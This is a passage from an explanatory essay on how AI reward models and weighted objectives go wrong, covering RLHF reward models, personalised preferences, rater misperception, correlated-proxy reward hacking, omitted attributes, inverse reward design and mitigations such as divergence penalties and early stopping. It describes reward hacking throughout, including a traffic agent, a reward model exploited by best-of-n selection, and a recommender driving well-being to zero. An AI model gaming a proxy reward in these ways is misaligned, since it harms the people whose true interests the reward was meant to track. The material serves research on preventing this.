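VRF's larger advantage on PRISM was in its predicted probabilities, whose average error fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This matters because the sizes of the rewards come from those probabilities. Overall accuracy can also hide failures on the questions where personal taste matters most. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and finds that even the best current models struggle.

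### Separate scores for named attributes

In one pair from PRISM, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was true at its last update and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from that choice how much she cared about accuracy, detail or caution. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model's single score as an attempt to approximate a weighted sum of such dimensions, and identifies this missing information as a source of error.

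Developers can instead train a separate score for each attribute and combine the scores with explicit weights. The jailbreak results suggest this could help, since the model trained only on harmlessness rarely preferred a jailbroken answer, and the one trained only on helpfulness judged helpfulness most accurately. Training separate scores requires knowing which instruction each rater followed, and datasets don't always record this.

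But once the features are named attributes, a weighted sum is a strong assumption again. Suppose a harmful answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0 for both. With equal weights, the harmful answer wins by 1. Doubling the weight on harmlessness lowers its total to −2, so the refusal wins. But the new weights would also make the chatbot refuse an ordinary question about cleaning products whose answer scores 3 and −2, and the chatbot would still prefer a harmful answer that scored 7 and −3 to a refusal.

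Letting the weights depend on the prompt would solve this. Harmlessness would get a high weight for requests about weapons and a lower one for requests about cleaning. The developers would then need enough comparisons for each kind of request to learn the weights, and a system that can tell the two kinds apart even when a user tries to disguise one as the other.

### What the rater thought she saw

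Raters can also make mistakes about what they are judging. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such approval as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, so that the robot learns that people value grasping.

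In their model, the value of the system's behavior is a weighted sum of its true features. The rater's feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. Suppose a rater scores chatbot answers and cares about accuracy and a confident tone. She gives 5 to a confident answer that she wrongly believes is accurate, and 4 to a hesitant answer that she correctly believes is accurate. A learner that uses only the true features assigns a weight of 5 to confidence and 4 to accuracy, and it would train the chatbot to prefer confident falsehoods to hesitant truths. A learner that accounts for her beliefs assigns 4 to accuracy and 1 to confidence, so it values the false answer at 1 and the hesitant one at 4.

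This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If every answer she saw had seemed both accurate and confident, the learner could recover only the sum of the two weights from her scores. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the value of everything the system might do if the feature combinations the rater believes she has seen span all possible combinations.

The learner also needs information about the rater's beliefs, which her feedback alone can't provide, just as the tennis players' serves couldn't reveal both their beliefs and their goals. Lang and Forré suggest estimating people's beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models. They show that the learner doesn't need the rater's exact features if a linear translation connects its features to hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They have not yet tested the proposal on real raters.

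## What a system does when its weights are wrong

Weights can predict choices well and still lead a system to act badly, because a system that searches for the highest score tends to find options unlike those the weights were learned from. In RLHF, for example, a reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those it was trained on, so training penalises the chatbot for moving far from its original answers.

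Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly and wrongly gives the other one a very high score. A test on random answers will show that the model is 99.9% accurate. But if a chatbot writes ten answers and returns the one with the highest score, it will return a wrongly scored answer about 1% of the time. If it writes 1,000, it will do so 63% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this way of choosing answers and notes that the more answers there are, the less the winner may resemble a typical one.

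*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same idea to define reward hacking. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as cars drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse. Optimising a proxy also lowered the true reward in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

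### Everything to one side

A relief agency divides its budget between food and clean water. Let x be the share for food and y the share for water, so x + y = 1, and let the true utility be √(xy). Utility is zero if either share is zero, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the budget is split evenly.

Near an even split, the best linear approximation gives food and water equal weights of 0.5. If a small error makes them 0.51 and 0.49, the approximation is still very good for the splits the agency normally considers:

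| Share for food | Score under the linear weights | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.498 | 0.490 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.502 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.508 | 0.300 |
| 100% | 0.510 | 0 |

When food gets between 40% and 60% of the budget, the score is off by at most about 0.012. But each extra percentage point for food raises the score slightly, so a system that maximises it spends the whole budget on food. Predicted utility rises from 0.50 to 0.51, but actual utility falls to zero.

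The weights may even be correct. If the agency currently spends 49% on food, 0.51 and 0.49 are the correct weights for small changes from that split. Equal weights would be little better, because the system would then score an even split the same as spending everything on food.

When the achievable outcomes form a solid with flat faces, a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers policies that trade off several costs over time, where the achievable combinations of costs form such a solid. A nonlinear objective may have its optimum inside a face.

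The fault here is linearity in the amounts rather than additivity. The logarithm of the true utility is ½ ln x + ½ ln y, which is additive and ranks every split correctly. If we put the wrong weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on these logarithms, the system spends 51% on food, and the true utility is 0.4999. The same error in the weights costs almost nothing once the model includes diminishing returns. (The logarithm would not rank lotteries between splits in the same way, so this repair works only when the results are certain.)

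### What the objective leaves out

A system can also do harm when all the weights it has are correct but some outcome variables have no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

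If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally, so utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement, because these are easier to measure. At first this can help, since moving to 5 of each gives a total of 20, the highest possible. But the system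 continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss comes from leaving out diversity and well-being, since true utility is linear with constant weights and the system's weights on revenue and engagement are right.

The loss in this example is limited because the attributes can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. The main condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if utility and resource costs are both additive, each attribute brings less and less utility per unit of resources as it increases, and costs never become negligible. Then, for any level of utility, the robot eventually pushes the person below it if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

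The result depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. A system that schedules trains gains nothing by making the station café worse unless doing so frees money or space for trains. The result is more worrying for a system with wide control over budgets, land or people's attention, because most things compete for these.

### Doubling or losing everyone

Many people would say that two lives are worth twice as much as one. A system that maximises expected utility, with utility proportional to the number of lives, will accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of people alive and a 49% chance of killing everyone. It accepts because the bet raises the expected number of people alive by 2%.

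The system will also accept the bet again. After ten rounds, the expected number of people is 1.02^10, or about 1.22, times the original, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. The expected number is that high only because, if anyone survives, there are 1,024 times as many people as at the start. If the system never stops, the expected number grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero.

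The economist Tyler Cowen put the bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, and accepted the bet provided the two Earths would not interact. Cowen objected that repeated bets would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". His view is consistent, and someone who holds it after thinking it through has not made an arithmetic error.

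Repeating a favourable bet often makes it safer, as it did for the hundred coin tosses that could each win $200 or lose $100. Those tosses had fixed stakes, so wins could make up for losses. Here each round puts everything won so far at stake, so a single loss ends the game.

A learned weight is poor evidence for accepting such a bet. If the utility of no survivors is zero, the system should accept only if doubling the population multiplies utility by more than 1/0.51, or about 1.961. If utility is the number of lives raised to the power 0.97 instead of 1, doubling multiplies it by 1.959, and the system should refuse. These two functions would be hard to distinguish with a survey. In a choice between saving one person for certain and a chance of saving five, someone with the linear function would gamble when the chance exceeded 20%, and someone with the other when it exceeded 21%. An analyst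 who rounded the power to 1 would predict almost every answer correctly, but the resulting system would accept a bet that risks everyone's life when it should refuse.

### When rough weights are good enough

There is also a well-known case for not worrying much about exact weights. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared expert judgement with weighted sums. Some of the sums had weights fitted to data. Others had equal weights, or random ones with only the sign chosen sensibly. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true results:

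| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and better than the fitted weights in two of three comparisons. Fitted weights did best in the third, psychiatric diagnosis, where there were 861 patients and only 11 test scores. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to predict better than equal weights.

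The ellipses show that an additive model can closely approximate values that are not additive. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. This formula consists entirely of interactions, yet a plain sum of the three variables has a correlation of 0.97 with it. The sum works because each variable affects the value in the same direction whatever the others are, which Dawes makes a condition for linear models to work well. For equal weights to work well, the variables should also not be negatively correlated. If they tend to rise together, most weightings rank the cases in much the same way.

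McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had already objected that predicting an outcome differs from choosing an option. Rejecting an option that is worse than another on every attribute doesn't require weights. The remaining options involve trade-offs, so their attributes are negatively correlated even if they were positively correlated in the full list.

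Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show the difference with eight cars scored on four attributes. Removing the plainly worse cars leaves four. Suppose the buyer's true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Equal weights give the four cars scores that correlate 0.90 with the true ones, but they rank the wrong car first, and she loses 17% of the utility she could have had. She could avoid this by saying only that the first two attributes matter more than the others. Weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, for example, rank the best car first.

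How much utility a wrong weight loses depends on the options. McClelland considers options along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Choosing with equal weights loses 10% of the best possible utility, and reversing the weights loses 40%. An estimate anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4 for the smaller weight loses at most 5%. Small errors matter more if the options lie almost on a straight line, as in the relief agency's budget. Equal weights can then lose 11% when the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

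Having few options helps only if all of them are acceptable. The Denver police once used equal weights to choose ammunition, balancing its power to stop an attacker against the injuries it caused. Dawes presents this as a success and points out that any weights would have chosen one of just eight bullets. McClelland calculates from the same study that if stopping power should have had a weight of 0.7, equal weights would give only 65% of the best possible utility. That loss is substantial, though much smaller than when a system can spend an entire budget on food.

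These calculations also assume that the true utility is a weighted sum and only the weights are wrong. The relief agency's utility was not a weighted sum. So rough weights are safest when the system chooses from a short list of acceptable options, the options fall within the range people were asked about, and each variable is either always good or always bad across that range. A system that can design its own options does not meet these conditions.

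### Uncertain weights

Keeping several possible sets of weights instead of one does not protect a system from wrong weights if it then maximises expected utility in the usual way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected utility over several sets of weights is the same as planning with their average.

For example, suppose the relief agency's system considers two sets of weights equally likely. One gives food 0.6 and water 0.4, and the other gives food 0.42 and water 0.58. The average weights are 0.51 for food and 0.49 for water, so the system spends everything on food, as before. If it instead chose the split that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, it would spend half on each, because both scores are then 0.5 and any other split lowers one of them. If both sets favoured food, however, it would still spend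 everything on food.

Inverse reward design is a way to decide which weights should stay on the list. It treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants in the environments she had in mind, rather than as an instruction for every environment. The robot works out what behaviour the written reward would produce in the training environment. It then considers a set of weights likely if that behaviour would score well under those weights:

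P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ e^(β × w · φ)

Here φ lists the expected feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If a feature never appears in training, its weight doesn't affect this probability, so the robot remains uncertain about that weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer looked at maps of dirt and grass and wrote a reward for reaching a target and keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. One that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst plausible weights mostly avoided it, even when it had no feature that identified lava. The method did less well when the robot first sorted each square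 into one of the familiar types of terrain, because the robot could then mistake lava for the target.

The cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Caution also makes the arbitrary zero a problem again, because adding a constant to every feature can change which plan has the best worst case. If one option's features are all set to zero, the robot chooses it over any single alternative unless the alternative is better under every plausible set of weights. The robot therefore needs a reference point, and the best one in the tests was its average behaviour in training.

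Uncertainty about weights doesn't help with the double-or-nothing bet. If utility is proportional to lives, the system will accept the bet under any positive weight. For uncertainty to help, the system would have to be uncertain about the shape of the utility function and consider shapes such as lives raised to the power of 0.97.

### Asking again and staying close

The relief agency could also ask about its weights more than once. If it spends 40% on food, the correct local weights are 0.61 for food and 0.41 for water. A system that asked only once would move the whole budget to food. If it instead moved five percentage points to food and asked again, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. After another five points, the weights would be equal and the system could stop.

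Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for objectives that can include only a few attributes at a time. The person includes the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use, and updates the list regularly. Each step improves her utility if the robot moves slowly enough and reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for included ones. Without that second condition, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. If the robot can also hold all omitted attributes constant, trading the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one at each step eventually reaches the best possible state. In practice, nobody can list everything that should stay constant. The proof also assumes that the person knows her local weights and can still change the robot's objective.

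A system that asks people for their weights again has to ask about trade-offs, not importance. Decision analysts often score each attribute from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, so an attribute's weight is the value of going from worst to best. If house prices on a list vary by $10,000 instead of $1,000, the weight on price should rise. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who directly stated how important each attribute was did not adjust their weights to the range. If the range changes and the system asks again how important each attribute is, people may therefore give the same weights, even though those weights are now wrong.

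When asking is impractical, designers can limit how far the system departs from familiar behaviour. The usual RLHF penalty does this by comparing the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because a small change in actions can have a large effect, as when a slight change in steering puts a car on a very different road. They instead penalise changes in how often the system encounters each situation and takes each action there. In all their test environments, this gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in action probabilities.

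Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and plan for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the ordinary behaviour. If r is the correlation, g the gain in the proxy and D the change in how often situations and actions occur, the true reward improves by at least:

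r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

D is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and is never less than g². With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 if D is 1 and 0.2 if D is 2. If D is 5, the true reward could fall by 0.4. The same gain in the score can be safe or dangerous depending on how much the system changed to get it. The guarantee disappears if the system enters entirely new situations, because the correlation does not cover them.

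In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty, and its results varied less as the correlation changed. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it optimises the worst case. A variant assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, which lets designers see which features could cause the most harm.

Other recent methods reduce the score directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before choosing the best answer, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards when either the reward model or people's preferences are uncertain. Both depend on recognising when a score is unreliable. In the example with 1,000 answers, a penalty would help only if the undeserving answer looked unusual.

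A simpler approach is to stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that true reward commonly rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy. It derives a stopping point from an upper limit on how much the two rewards can differ. Past that point, at least one possible true reward would start to fall, but most of the others would still be rising. The system therefore usually gives up some benefit to avoid a harm that might not have happened. If designers underestimate how wrong their weights are, the system will still stop too late.
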